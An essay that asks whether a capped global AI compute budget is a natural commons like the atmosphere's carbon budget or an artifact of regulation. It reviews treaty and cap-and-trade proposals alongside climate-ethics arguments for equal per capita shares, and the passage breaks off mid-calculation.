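# Is a capped AI compute budget a natural commons or a creation of regulation?

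## Which limits on AI compute leave something to divide

Advanced AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power (compute), and several proposals for slowing their development would limit how much anyone may use. Some of these proposals set a total for all countries and companies together, so somebody has to decide who gets how much. Writers on climate ethics have long faced a similar problem with greenhouse gases. One familiar answer is that every person has an equal claim, because the atmosphere can absorb only so much and nobody made it. Is a compute budget a limited resource of that kind, or does a treaty create what it shares out, so that the argument about the atmosphere doesn't apply?

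### Compute and the case for limiting it

Compute comes from specialised chips, packed by the thousand into data centres. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference.

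*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the largest training runs at close to 10^27 FLOP and estimates that an average exchange with a large chatbot takes about 8 × 10^14. But OpenAI was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, answering them would take roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, nearly as much as one of the largest training runs.

The most sweeping case for limiting AI compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that developers are not on track to make such systems safe before they build them, and that failure could mean human extinction. AI gets more capable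 partly through larger training runs and partly through better algorithms. Inspectors can monitor large runs far more easily, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, while a researcher can memorize an algorithm and take it elsewhere. Very few firms can make those chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that a single company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that another, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors.

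Compute is still only a stand-in for the danger that worries Scher and colleagues. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system, and better algorithms yield more capable models from the same number of training FLOP every year. Because a fixed limit on compute therefore doesn't fix a limit on capability, their draft also restricts some AI research.

### A ceiling, a budget and a limit on factories

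People use the phrase "compute cap" for at least three different rules, and the question of fair shares looks quite different under each.

A per-run ceiling limits the compute of each training run separately, so it creates no shared total to divide. Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. If a laboratory in Toronto trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, a laboratory in Seoul may still use as much compute in a run as before, and this would remain true if ten thousand more laboratories did the same. Laboratories might complain that the ceiling is too low, or that it favors those that already own good models, but they can't complain that another laboratory used up their share.

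An aggregate cap limits the total compute that all users take. If B is the budget for a year and c₁, c₂ and so on are the amounts that individual users take, the rule is c₁ + c₂ + … ≤ B. If B is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP would exhaust it, as would a single run of the largest size that Bornstein and Bedi describe, and anyone else would have to wait until January. If the budget also covered inference, OpenAI's chatbot traffic would use nearly three quarters of it on Bornstein and Bedi's figures, before anyone trained a model.

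The third rule limits how many chips factories may make. It limits use indirectly, because each chip can do only so much arithmetic in a year, and next year's stock of chips cannot exceed this year's plus the new production the rule allows. This leaves something to divide, but perhaps not much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If a treaty let factories add two million a year and gave every country an equal share of those, chips that predate the treaty would still make up about nine tenths of the stock after the first year. Those chips would stay with whoever had bought them, so countries' shares of compute would still be far from equal.

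An aggregate cap adds a shortage of permits to the existing shortage of compute, where a permit is a legal permission to build or use one unit of the capped total. Chips are already scarce, in that people would take more of them than there are if they were free. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) reported in April 2026 that frontier laboratories feared they had secured too little compute, even though there was no cap. That shortage eases over time, because high prices pay for new factories and power plants. Companies can't relieve a shortage of permits the same way, because only the body that set the total can issue them.

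The everyday meaning of "permit" is wider than this, which causes some confusion. An inspector who approves a training run under a ceiling also gives permission, but the approval uses nothing up, so the next applicant can get one too.

Economists call something a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep people from using it and one person's use leaves less for others, as with fish in the open sea. Such a resource can be made by people, as an irrigation system is. A natural resource is something useful that exists without human production, such as ore, sunlight or air. A natural commons is a natural resource to which everyone is thought to have a claim before any law assigns it, which is a moral idea more than an economic one. Under an aggregate compute cap, one user's taking clearly leaves less for others. This does not show that the budget is natural, or even that it is a common-pool resource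 in the strict sense, since an authority that issues permits can easily refuse one. The budget may instead be a regulatory artifact, meaning a thing, or a shortage of a thing, that exists only because a rule created it.

### What the actual proposals would cap

No aggregate cap on AI compute is in force. Only a few proposals exist, and their titles don't reliably indicate their design.

In Andrea Miotti's 2023 treaty draft, the main provision is called a global compute cap, but it bans developing any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. This limits each system, so the world's total compute could still grow without limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including a 2025 version of another by Miotti and colleagues. That one includes prior approval of training runs, licences for developers and a registry of chip locations, but no cap on chip production.

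The MIRI draft of November 2025 is mostly a set of ceilings as well. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. By the estimates they use, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal. They would also forbid anyone to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and an H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) This limit also applies to each site separately, so one owner's chips don't reduce the number another owner may have.

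Koopmanschap and Barten list only two of their eight proposals as having caps on chip production, the MIRI draft and a 2025 plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. One measure they describe from the MIRI draft is a halt to production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. The halt could shrink the world's supply of chips, but it is a condition on factories and does not by itself set a number of chips for the parties to share.

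Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes the clearest example of an aggregate cap, drawing on the European Union's trading system for carbon emissions. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available to those runs in a given period, and require developers to hold tradable permits for the compute they use. The permits would be risk-weighted, so the number required per unit of compute would rise or fall depending on how independent evaluators assessed a developer's safeguards.

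Because of the weighting, the cap limits permits rather than actual compute. A run of size c by a developer with multiplier m needs m × c in permits. Christoph gives no figures, but suppose that the budget is 10^27 and every run is 10^26 FLOP. The budget holds twenty runs if all the developers have good safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, but only five if they all have poor safeguards and a multiplier of 2. The actual compute in use can therefore vary fourfold under the same cap, which fits Christoph's remark that compute is not harm. Runs that do not count as high-stakes need no permits, so the scheme leaves nothing to divide among them. A developer might also split a large job into small runs to avoid needing permits, a danger that Christoph acknowledges.

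Bornstein and Bedi want to cap the computation that companies use to deploy AI. They hope to cut emissions and to let academics and small firms earn money from being efficient, aims that have little to do with catastrophe. Whether such a scheme has a fixed total depends on how the authority hands out allowances, the emissions-trading term for permits. Bornstein and Bedi review two common ways to distribute them for free. One of these, grandfathering, gives each company a fraction of its past use: A = γ × H, where A is the allowance, H is past use and γ is between zero and one. With γ at 0.9, two companies that used 6 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP would receive 5.4 × 10^26 and 3.6 × 10^26. The total is fixed at 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and past use already determines each company's share.

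Under benchmarking, by contrast, the authority sets an efficiency standard, such as a number of FLOP per unit of output, and a company's allowance depends on how much it produces. A company that doubles its output can double its allowance without reducing its rivals' allowances. In a pure version of this method, the total of all allowances rises and falls with production. The method rewards efficiency, but it provides no fixed stock to share equally, even when it is called cap-and-trade.

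The most elaborate proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group calls Plan A. Published in July 2026, it is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, the group gives it or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

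Plan A mixes all the designs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, which the two governments raise together over time. Nobody uses up this ceiling, so it creates no shares to divide. The plan also caps production, which does create shares. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes a passage from the plan in which countries cap their total production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest bidder, let the buyers trade them, and distribute the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

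Other caps apply to particular uses. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, lists worldwide limits on inference that depend on how much privacy the user gets: 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of what people type, 100 million for services that offer this protection only with some probability, and 100 billion for services without it. Under these limits, everyone who wanted to use AI privately would share a small pool of compute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the plan's reserve measure for ordinary computers. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments might need to extend cap-and-trade to it or have manufacturers redesign the chips to be useless for training.

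Summaries of Plan A differ on how tight the production cap is. Rodriguez and Cox describe nations using compute cap-and-trade to hold growth to one doubling a year, while the scenario itself allows total robot and compute production to grow fourfold a year. Over five years, doubling multiplies a quantity by 32 and quadrupling multiplies it by 1,024. The doubling probably refers to the growth of the economy, which the scenario puts at about 85% a year by 2032–33. The fourfold limit applies to the machines, so it is the figure to use for compute.

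Scarcity depends on demand as well as supply. In the scenario, the cap lets production quadruple every year, but demand grows even faster. By 2032 the American cap stands at 5 billion H100-equivalents, hundreds of times the number of frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, and 80 million robots. Companies are still so desperate for more that a permit to build one robot costs around $200,000.

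## The argument for equal shares of the atmosphere

Governments argued over how to divide greenhouse gas emissions long before anyone proposed capping computing power. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, published *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They objected to statistics that blamed poor countries for a large part of the problem, and proposed dividing the planet's capacity to absorb these gases among countries according to population. Philosophers such as Peter Singer, Steve Vanderheiden and John Broome have since defended much the same idea, known as the equal per capita view, that each person is entitled to an equal share of a limited total. Whether their argument also applies to a compute budget depends on what it assumes about the atmosphere.

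### The premises

Emitters use up absorptive capacity, the amount of greenhouse gas that air, oceans and land can take up before warming passes a chosen limit. The emissions budget is the total that people can still emit without passing that limit. Writers stress different steps, but the argument for equal shares runs roughly as follows.

1. To emit greenhouse gas is to use up part of the earth's absorptive capacity.
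2. Nobody made this capacity.
3. Nobody has a stronger prior claim to it than anyone else.
4. It is limited, and whatever one person uses is no longer there for others.
5. If people must share something limited that nobody made and nobody has a special claim to, each should get an equal share.

It follows that each person is due an equal share of the right to emit.

Defenders of the argument have said little about why the shares should be equal. Mathie (2022), in *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims*, collects several of their statements. Singer calls everyone's equal claim to the atmosphere "self-evidently fair", at least as a starting point. Agarwal wrote in 2002 that the atmosphere is common property to which every human being has an equal right. Torpman (2020), in *Isolationism and the equal per capita view*, quotes Broome as saying it "seems obvious"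 that nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else.

Vanderheiden offers more of an argument, borrowing a principle from Charles Beitz, who had extended John Rawls's argument about talent. On Rawls's view, nobody deserves to be born talented, so a just society should redistribute some of the advantages that talent brings. Beitz added that nobody deserves to be born on top of an oil field either. He thought the case for redistributing oil was stronger, because a talent is part of a person, while oil belongs to nobody until somebody takes it. Governments reply that the oil under their territory is theirs. Vanderheiden avoids that objection by applying Beitz's principle only to goods outside national borders, and he counts the atmosphere among them. The rest of his case is mostly that no good argument supports unequal shares, so equality is the default. Mathie wonders whether this gets further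 than Singer's appeal to self-evidence. The worry is fair, since anyone who wants a larger share will say there is a good argument for one.

### What "nobody made it" contributes

A farmer who grows wheat has a claim to it that her neighbours lack. Nobody made the earth's capacity to absorb emissions, so nobody can demand a larger share of it as its maker. That premise alone does not settle whether the capacity belongs to everyone or to whoever takes it first, which depends on a theory of original ownership.

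Left-libertarians hold that people own themselves and that everyone has an equal claim to the natural world. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, concludes that each person's rights to natural resources amount to an unconditional grant of capital. Under a scheme like this, people who take more than an equal share owe the others the value of the excess, so the land and ore themselves don't have to be divided equally. The libertarian Eric Mack argued in a 2012 symposium on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that there is no fundamental equal right to raw materials. One can agree with Steiner that nobody made the ore and still side with Mack, because they disagree about what people may do with things that nobody made.

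Moellendorf (2011), in *Common atmospheric ownership and equal emissions entitlements*, asks which liberals should believe that the atmosphere is everyone's common property. He finds that this belief plausibly follows from two libertarian views descended from John Locke. It is consistent with egalitarian liberalism but has a weaker foundation there, even though some egalitarian liberals endorse equal emissions. Readers who favor equal shares because they value equality may therefore find that the property claim supporting those shares comes from a tradition they otherwise reject.

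Common ownership also doesn't settle much until somebody specifies the rules. One possible rule lets anyone use the air as long as they don't exclude others, so heavy users do nothing wrong. Another requires majority approval for every use, and the majority could vote for any division it liked. Equal shares come from a third rule, under which users must pay everyone else a per capita share of what the resource is worth. This rule equalizes money rather than tonnes of gas. Dominic Roser and Christian Seidel suggest that the atmosphere may belong to nobody instead of everybody. A defender of equal shares can accept this. Locke allowed people to take unowned land only if they left "enough and as good" for others, and some left-libertarians read this as a duty to leave everyone else an equal share, whether or not anyone originally owned the resource.

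Risse, in *Global Political Philosophy*, starts from the idea that humanity collectively owns the earth, but he rejects equal shares. As Anna Stilz explains in *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014), the idea is that any claim to control part of the planet must be compatible with the equal moral status of all human beings, since none of them created its resources or specially deserves them. Risse thinks that without property law, everyone would have a natural right to use the earth to meet basic needs. Property laws are legitimate, in his view, only if people can still meet those needs, from the earth or in some other way, which guarantees them much less than an equal share. Stilz doubts that "ownership" is the right word once property law exists. If she owns a house and yard under New Jersey law, she finds it unclear what part of them humanity still owns.

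People think of the atmosphere as common property because everyone needs it and nobody created it. Risse objects to Singer that these reasons apply to the whole earth, and so support common ownership of all of it. People who own something in common don't have to divide every part of it. Risse sees no more reason to share out the atmosphere's absorptive capacity than to share out each nugget of gold found on the ocean floor. Risse (2008), in *Who Should Shoulder the Burden*, had already proposed a different arrangement, in which polluters and those best able to pay bear the costs.

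Gold can lie on the ocean floor until somebody wants it, whereas an emissions cap can't operate until somebody decides who may emit. Defenders of equal shares could point to this difference, but it shows only that there must be some rule. Risse agrees that there must be one, since he thinks common ownership forbids leaving the matter to self-serving bargaining. Chris Armstrong's *Natural Resources* helps explain why Risse's objection has force. Hardly anyone wants to divide natural resources themselves equally, and it isn't clear whether one would do it by weight or by volume. People usually claim an equal share of the benefits instead. Carbon dioxide is conveniently measured in tonnes, which may make equal division look more sensible for emissions than for gold.

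### Who might have a prior claim

If equal shares are the default, a country could still justify a larger share by showing a special claim. The two obvious candidates are countries that have emitted a lot and countries with a lot of forest.

Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, uses Locke's theory of property to make a case for the heavy emitters. Grandfathering bases shares on past use, which seems to reward pollution. But if people can come to own unowned land by using it, perhaps industrial countries acquired a right to part of the atmosphere's absorptive capacity in the same way.

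A claim based on first use has difficulty meeting Locke's condition that the first users leave enough for others. Pierrehumbert (2013), in *Cumulative Carbon and Just Allocation of the Global Carbon Commons*, calculates that North America had exceeded its equal share by 1970 if all past emissions count, while no major developing country had exceeded its own when he wrote. The atmosphere's capacity also does not grow back on any useful timescale. Fishing countries can agree on a catch that the stock replaces every year, but warming from carbon dioxide persists for about a thousand years after emissions stop, so everyone's emissions from fossil fuels eventually have to fall essentially to zero. An emitter in 1900 may have had no reason to think that anyone would run short. Risse argues that this excuse ended by 1990 at the latest, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the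 United Nations' scientific body on the subject, published its first report. Reliance on old habits may still be a reason to phase in cuts, but it is hard to see how it could create a permanent property right.

Claims to extra permits based on forests are harder to dismiss. In the University of Bristol's *Sharing the world's natural resources*, Megan Blomfield points out that oceans, soils and plants absorb carbon dioxide, not the atmosphere. The ocean may be a commons too, but most soil and vegetation lies inside some state's borders. Brazil could therefore ask for more permits per person because it has the Amazon, and Blomfield thinks international law would support this. According to Mathie, Vanderheiden knew that land absorbs some of the carbon dioxide and wrote of "atmospheric absorptive capacity" only for brevity. The shorthand obscured a problem for his argument, since he had restricted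 Beitz's principle to goods outside national borders. In *Sharing the Global Emissions Budget* (2019), Blomfield argues that supporters of the commons argument must either reject these territorial claims or explain why permits should be equal despite them.

This correction is substantial. Pierrehumbert estimated that land ecosystems take up one to three billion tonnes of carbon a year, or roughly 4 to 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, though he warned that warming speeds up decay and could turn the land into a net source. Forests also cast doubt on the premise that nobody made the capacity to absorb carbon. Even the Amazon, which nobody manufactured, survives only because people have refrained from cutting it down. Blomfield notes that many forests and soils are as they are because of what the people living there decided over centuries.

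Mathie defends equal shares by dropping Vanderheiden's restriction and going back to Beitz. A country no more deserves its forests than its oil, so other people may have a claim to both. Blomfield replies that forests differ from oil because communities become attached to them and shape their identities around them. Mathie's best answer, which Mathie credits to Armstrong, is that people are attached to the trees, not to their capacity to absorb carbon. Cutting down the forest would wrong them, but they suffer no comparable harm if it absorbs carbon dioxide from a foreign power station. The forest would do so anyway, since the air mixes everybody's emissions and no government can reserve its trees for its own emissions. The attachment argument fits soil even less well, since soil holds at least twice as much carbon as the atmosphere and can extend eight metres below ground.

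National borders are a poor guide to whose identity a landscape has shaped. Mathie imagines a Hungarian who has spent long periods over thirty years volunteering in the Peruvian Amazon. Her identity seems at least as bound up with the rainforest as that of someone who grew up in the middle of São Paulo, yet a scheme based on territory would credit the city dweller and ignore her. The argument from self-determination is that a state needs control of its resources to govern itself. It surely needs control of some, but Armstrong, whom Mathie again follows, observes that no credible view requires control of all of them.

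Mathie's defence works if one accepts Beitz's principle, but that principle is open to serious doubt. Blomfield asks whether Britain can keep its shale gas, or Iceland its geothermal energy, if Brazil has no special claim to the capacity of its forests. Someone who follows Beitz can answer that they can't, so Mathie's position is at least consistent. But the original argument was attractive partly because it seemed to settle emissions without reopening the ownership of every oil field. Blomfield also notes that conserving a forest means giving up other uses of the land. A treaty could pay forest countries for this without giving their citizens extra permits. Mathie allows for another compromise, in which states keep the rights to their forests and negotiators adjust the remaining shares so that everyone's total is equal.

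### Dividing emissions apart from everything else

Simon Caney objects to giving emissions their own principle of distribution, and his objection would apply even if no forest lay inside a border. In the passages that Torpman quotes, Caney argues that justice concerns each person's total package of goods, so someone with fewer permits but more of other things may have no complaint. People also want emissions only for what they provide, such as warm houses and transport, and a village with enough solar panels can have these with few permits or none. Caney calls treating emissions separately the method of isolation. He would rather decide who may emit by considering trade, poverty, health and other matters of global justice as well.

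One of Torpman's two answers is that some emissions have no substitute at present, because people can't yet grow food or move water without them. This is right, but Torpman concedes that an opponent could use it to argue that everyone must have enough permits, rather than an equal share of them.

The other answer is better. Even if the total package is what matters, permits are poorly suited to equalizing it. An authority that tried would have to know what everybody already owns and needs, and how well each person can turn emissions into a decent life. Money is much easier to redistribute, so the authority could divide permits equally and address the remaining inequality through taxes and transfers. Torpman points out that two other critics of equal shares, Eric Posner and David Weisbach, make a similar argument that nobody should use a climate treaty to redistribute wealth if there are better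 ways to do it.

Critics also complain that equal permits ignore unequal needs. Torpman replies with a version of the view that counts past emissions. Under it, Bangladeshis, who emit about half a tonne each per year, would be allowed roughly half a tonne more, plus an extra amount because they have emitted so little in the past. They could sell whatever they didn't use. Posner and Weisbach object that some poor countries have very high emissions per person and would lose, perhaps badly. Those countries would need other help alongside the equal division.

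Torpman shows that someone who cares about overall equality can accept equal permits, but it's less clear that they have to. Selling all the permits and sending the money to the poorest people might do more for overall equality, and it wouldn't require an authority to know how well each person uses emissions. Margalioth and Rudich (2013), in *Close Examination of the Principle of Global Per-Capita Allocation*, examine the considerations that writers offer for and against equal shares and find no general moral principle behind them. They do think that these considerations generally favour developing countries. Equal shares would often favour those countries too, so people can easily mistake an argument that poor countries should get more for an argument that everyone should get the same.

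### How natural is the emissions budget?

The atmosphere has no point at which it is full, although the argument so far treats its absorptive capacity like a tank. Pierrehumbert explains that warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon that people have ever emitted. People must therefore negotiate how much warming they will tolerate and convert that limit into tonnes before there is a quantity to divide. They must also choose how sure they want to be of staying below the limit, because scientists can't predict the warming exactly.

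These choices make an enormous difference. Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, provide the newest estimates. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*, which draws on the same project, puts the remaining budget at about 130 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. For an 83% chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives only 30 gigatonnes. For 2 °C, the IPCC's 2021 report gave a budget of 1,350 gigatonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance. Emissions since then have used up about 250 of these, which leaves around 1,100. With a world population of about 8.3 billion and emissions of 42.2 gigatonnes in 2025, the equal shares come out like this:

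| Warming limit | Chance of staying below it | Budget at the start of 2026 (gigatonnes) | Equal share (tonnes per person) | How long it lasts at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 83% | 30 | 3.6 | 8½ months |
| 1.5 °C | 50% | 130 | 16 | 3 years |
| 2 °C | 50% | about 1,100 | about 130 | 26 years |

The 2 °C figures are rough and may be too high. Subtracting the same 250 gigatonnes from the IPCC's 2021 budget of 500 gigatonnes for an even chance of 1.5 °C gives nearly twice the newest estimate, because scientists have revised their calculations as well as counting new emissions. Still, no plausible revision would close the gap between the rows. A person's equal share is more than thirty times as large under the loosest of these targets as under the strictest, which would have run out in September 2026.

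In the IPCC's 2021 figures, a budget of 900 gigatonnes of CO2 gave an 83% chance of staying below 2 °C and a 17% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. A government could present the same budget, with the same effect on the climate, as cautious or reckless depending on which target it cited.

So the budget is partly physical and partly chosen. People choose the limit on warming, but they don't choose how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, and further emissions would still cause further warming if countries tore up their treaty. Defenders of equal shares can reply that choosing a limit sets the size of the budget and leaves open how to divide it. That seems right for people alive today, but the limit also divides the capacity between them and later generations. Moellendorf argues that if the atmosphere is common property, fairness to later generations requires the present one either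 to keep emissions below what the climate system can absorb without disturbance or to compensate them for failing to do so. Neither 1.5 nor 2 °C meets the first condition, so anyone who accepts common ownership should conclude that the present generation would owe later ones compensation for part of even the smallest budget in the table.

Müller (2001), in *Fair Compromise in a Morally Complex World*, reported that those debating national emission quotas did not agree on whether they were dividing a natural resource. He thought this mattered a great deal because, if quotas are not shares of a resource, equal division per person loses its claim to fairness, while grandfathering can still be defended. Its supporters can drop the question of ownership and ask every country to cut its emissions by the same percentage, which sounds like equal sacrifice.

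Some proposals avoid the language of resources by regulating emissions per unit of economic output instead. Müller worked out what would happen if every country had to make the same proportional improvement on its 1995 level by 2020. If E is a country's emissions, GDP its economic output and R the fraction of its 1995 emissions per unit of output that it may keep, its quota is

quota = R × GDP₂₀₂₀ × (E₁₉₉₅ / GDP₁₉₉₅).

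Rearranging gives R × E₁₉₉₅ × (GDP₂₀₂₀ / GDP₁₉₉₅), which is past emissions multiplied by economic growth. This is grandfathering with a bonus for countries that grow quickly, so changing the vocabulary had not removed the question of fair shares. In Müller's simulation, the least developed countries would have had to emit 13% less than projected, around twice the cut for any other developing region except Latin America.

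Müller believed that quotas are a natural resource, mainly because countries can sell them. Under a compromise that gave three-quarters weight to equal shares and one-quarter to grandfathering, he projected that India would earn an average of $33.5 billion a year from selling permits, more than its export earnings in 1995. He argued that it is difficult to deny that something so valuable is a "(natural) resource". He put "natural" in brackets, although that is the part of the claim that needs an argument. Taxi licences can also be very valuable in a city that issues few of them, but they are created by regulation. A high price shows that permits are scarce and useful, but not whether the scarcity comes from physics or from a rule.

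Müller may have exaggerated how much the case for equal shares depends on the resource being natural, because in one of his own examples he defends equal shares of something a regulator created. A firm receives free permits that cover twenty kilometres of driving a day and has to divide them between two new employees, Arthur and Bert. Both chose where to live purely by taste, Arthur in a country cottage and Bert near the office. Müller thinks each should get ten kilometres' worth, even though Arthur drives much further, because the permits are a benefit from the state and neither man has a special claim to them.

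## What is natural and what is made in a unit of permitted compute

A regulator created the permits that Müller's Arthur and Bert had to divide, but car exhaust warms the planet whether or not anybody licenses driving. Examining the parts of a compute permit can help show whether it also limits something that no regulator created.

### The layers of a chip-year

Suppose a treaty measures compute in chip-years, each being the use of one advanced AI chip for a year. To use a chip-year legally, a company needs a working chip, electricity to run it and a permit. It will probably pay more than these cost to provide, because other companies want the same chip-year. Governments would have little reason to ration chip-years unless some uses of them were very dangerous.

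Making chips and electricity takes natural materials. Chip factories, for example, need helium to cool their machines and prevent contamination, and the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, reports that no substitute can match it for high-performance chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 war in the Middle East damaged its plants. People who think everyone has an equal claim to natural resources may therefore want a share of what this helium is worth. But their claim would be just as strong if a hospital used the gas in a scanner, and it wouldn't grow when a treaty made finished chips more valuable. A cap would probably make their share worth less, since factories that make fewer chips need less helium.

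The permit is purely legal and costs almost nothing to produce. Its value is scarcity rent, the part of a price above production cost that buyers pay because supply is limited. Reich (1964), in *The New Property*, describes this in the case of New York taxi medallions, the metal plates that licensed a cab. A cab owner paid the city only $200 a year for one, but the city had issued no new transferable medallions since 1937, and by 1961 they were selling for $21,000 to $23,000. A few licences were not transferable and so had no market price. Their holders presumably still benefited from having so few competitors, which suggests that scarcity rent remains under a ban on trading, even though no market price reveals it.

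When governments write a treaty, they create the permit but not the danger. Whether people can use up a society's tolerance for danger is a separate question from whether they can use up compute.

### What would still be scarce after repeal

One way to separate these layers is to ask what would still be scarce if governments repealed the rule tomorrow.

If governments abandoned every climate treaty, emission permits would become worthless and the official budget would disappear, but people would still be using up the remaining amount they could emit before warming became intolerable.

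Compute permits would become worthless after repeal too. Chips would still be scarce, but only in the way that bicycles are, since factories can make more. A laboratory in Toronto that trains a very large model this year doesn't leave less computing for Seoul next year, and its spending may help to pay for the next factory. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in Toronto leaves less room for emissions from Seoul for centuries.

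The repeal test shows only which shortages depend on the rule. As the bicycles show, a shortage that survives repeal needn't be natural. The commons argument requires something that would be scarce without the rule and that nobody made. Absorptive capacity meets both conditions, or nearly does, since people have helped preserve it by keeping forests standing. Chips meet only the first condition, because people made them, and permits meet neither.

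Prices are a poor guide to whether a limit is natural or made by regulation. Before governments introduced carbon taxes and permits, emitting carbon dioxide was free only because nobody could charge for it, and the atmosphere's capacity was running down all the same. The whole price of an emission permit therefore comes from regulation, while chips have a price without any. Looking only at prices could make the limits of the atmosphere seem artificial and the limits on compute seem natural.

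### The artifact argument

The objection to treating a compute budget as a commons has three premises. It can be called the artifact argument because it treats the budget as an artifact of regulation.

1. Without the cap, permitted compute would not be scarce.
2. Something that exists only because of a rule had no owners before the rule.
3. People are entitled to equal shares of a commons only if they had a common claim to it before anyone divided it.

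It follows that nobody is owed an equal share of compute permits as part-owner of a commons.

The premise about common claims is close to a definition, so the argument depends mainly on the other two. One might doubt that people lose nothing when a rule creates permits. Suppose a town with a long beach decides that only a hundred people a day may swim. Before the rule, there were no swimming permits and there was plenty of room for everybody. Residents who don't get a permit still have a complaint, because the town has taken away their freedom to swim. A compute cap does something similar when it forbids everybody to use large amounts of compute and then exempts a few.

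This complaint is reasonable, but it is about how the town treats the residents and doesn't depend on their owning the sea. They could complain just as much if the town rationed whistling. The complaint may well support equal permits, but it doesn't show that there was a commons. With compute, most people also lose a freedom they could never have afforded to use.

### Compute was scarce in 2026 without a cap

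AI companies were short of almost everything in 2026, which seems at first to contradict the premise that compute would not be scarce without a cap. According to the IEA, one constraint in 2025 was packaging, the last stage of chip production, which encloses the silicon and manages its power and heat. From the second half of that year, factories also couldn't make enough high-bandwidth memory. The leading AI chip systems contained less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and were due to contain more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026.

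Electricity was a problem too. Buyers waited two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines, and a grid connection could take five to ten years in many places. By November the grid had become the main worry. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) reported the IEA's finding that power production and distribution were barely keeping up with AI data centres.

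These shortages pushed up rental prices. Jeong (정, 2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the price of renting an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in one month, although Nvidia had launched the chip in 2022. Companies that couldn't get newer chips were apparently turning to old ones. A chip that already exists doesn't become more expensive to make, so most of the increase was presumably scarcity rent, which arose without a treaty.

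A cap would have no effect if governments set it too high. The IEA cites estimates that memory factories can make enough memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Data-centre builders often measure computing equipment by the power it draws. If a treaty allowed 30 gigawatts a year, companies would run out of memory before they ran out of permits, and the permits would be worth nothing. If it allowed 10, companies would have memory to spare and would compete for permits.

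Compute was already scarce, and a cap only adds to that scarcity, so the premise needs a small correction. The artifact argument still holds, because the older shortages are mostly of things that people make, and a shortage of chips doesn't give humanity a common claim to them.

The older shortages should also ease. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Another bottleneck may replace it, as grid capacity seems to be doing, but companies can relieve that one too by building more. A decade-long cap, as in Plan A, would outlast most of the shortages of 2026.

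Some of the scarcity that predates a cap comes from other rules. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and later invited applications for 200 megawatts of extra capacity. In the United States, opposition and other local concerns blocked or delayed 20 projects worth an estimated $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Grid operators also have to study a large project before they connect it, and there is a backlog of studies. Repealing a compute cap would leave all these obstacles in place, so a shortage that the cap didn't cause isn't necessarily physical.

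### How much of the price comes from the cap

An invented example helps separate the two kinds of scarcity. Suppose it costs $10,000 to supply a chip-year, including electricity, a share of the chip's purchase price and a normal return for the owner. Without a cap, factories can't keep up with demand, and the two million chip-years available sell for $14,000 each. Governments then limit use to one million, and the price rises to $25,000, at which point half of the buyers have dropped out.

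The scarcity rent on each chip-year is now $15,000, the difference between its price and what it costs to supply. It has two parts:

(14,000 − 10,000) + (25,000 − 14,000) = 4,000 + 11,000.

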